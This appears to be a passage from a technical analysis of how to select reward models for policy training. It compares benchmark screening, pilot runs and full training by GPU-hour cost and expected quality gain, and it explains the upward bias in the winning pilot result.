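Suppose a team has 100 candidate reward models, and the quality of the policies they would produce has a standard deviation of 2 points. A benchmark takes 1 GPU-hour per candidate, and its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with final quality. A pilot takes 100 GPU-hours and measures final quality with an error of about 1 point. A full training run takes 1,000 GPU-hours. If quality, benchmark scores and pilot errors are normally distributed, the average results are as follows.

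| Method of choosing | Cost of choosing (GPU-hours) | Gain over a random candidate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top benchmark score | 100 | 2.5 |
| Run pilots on five random candidates | 500 | 2.1 |
| Run pilots on the top five by benchmark score | 600 | 3.8 |
| Run full training with all 100 and measure perfectly | 100,000 | 5.0 |

Combining the benchmark with pilots reduces average regret from 2.5 points to 1.2 and uses less than 1% of the compute needed to try every candidate. Running pilots on the top ten instead of the top five would take another 500 GPU-hours and reduce regret by about 0.3 points more.

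The plan assumes the benchmark is at least somewhat informative. If its correlation with final quality were zero, the pilots would still gain 2.1 points, the same as with five random candidates. If the correlation were negative, as it was among the 14 decent reward models in the PPO runs, the shortlist would be worse than a random one. The team should first exclude reward models from other lineages, or include a few of its own regardless of their benchmark scores.

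After the pilots, the team trains a policy in full with the winning reward model and tests that policy on new prompts. The winner's pilot result will be about 0.6 points too high on average, because the team chose it as the highest of five noisy results. Suppose the team already has a policy 4 points better than the average candidate would produce. The winner's pilot result would typically be 4.4 points above that average, which would favor replacing the existing policy. The new test would give about 3.8, so the team should keep its existing policy.
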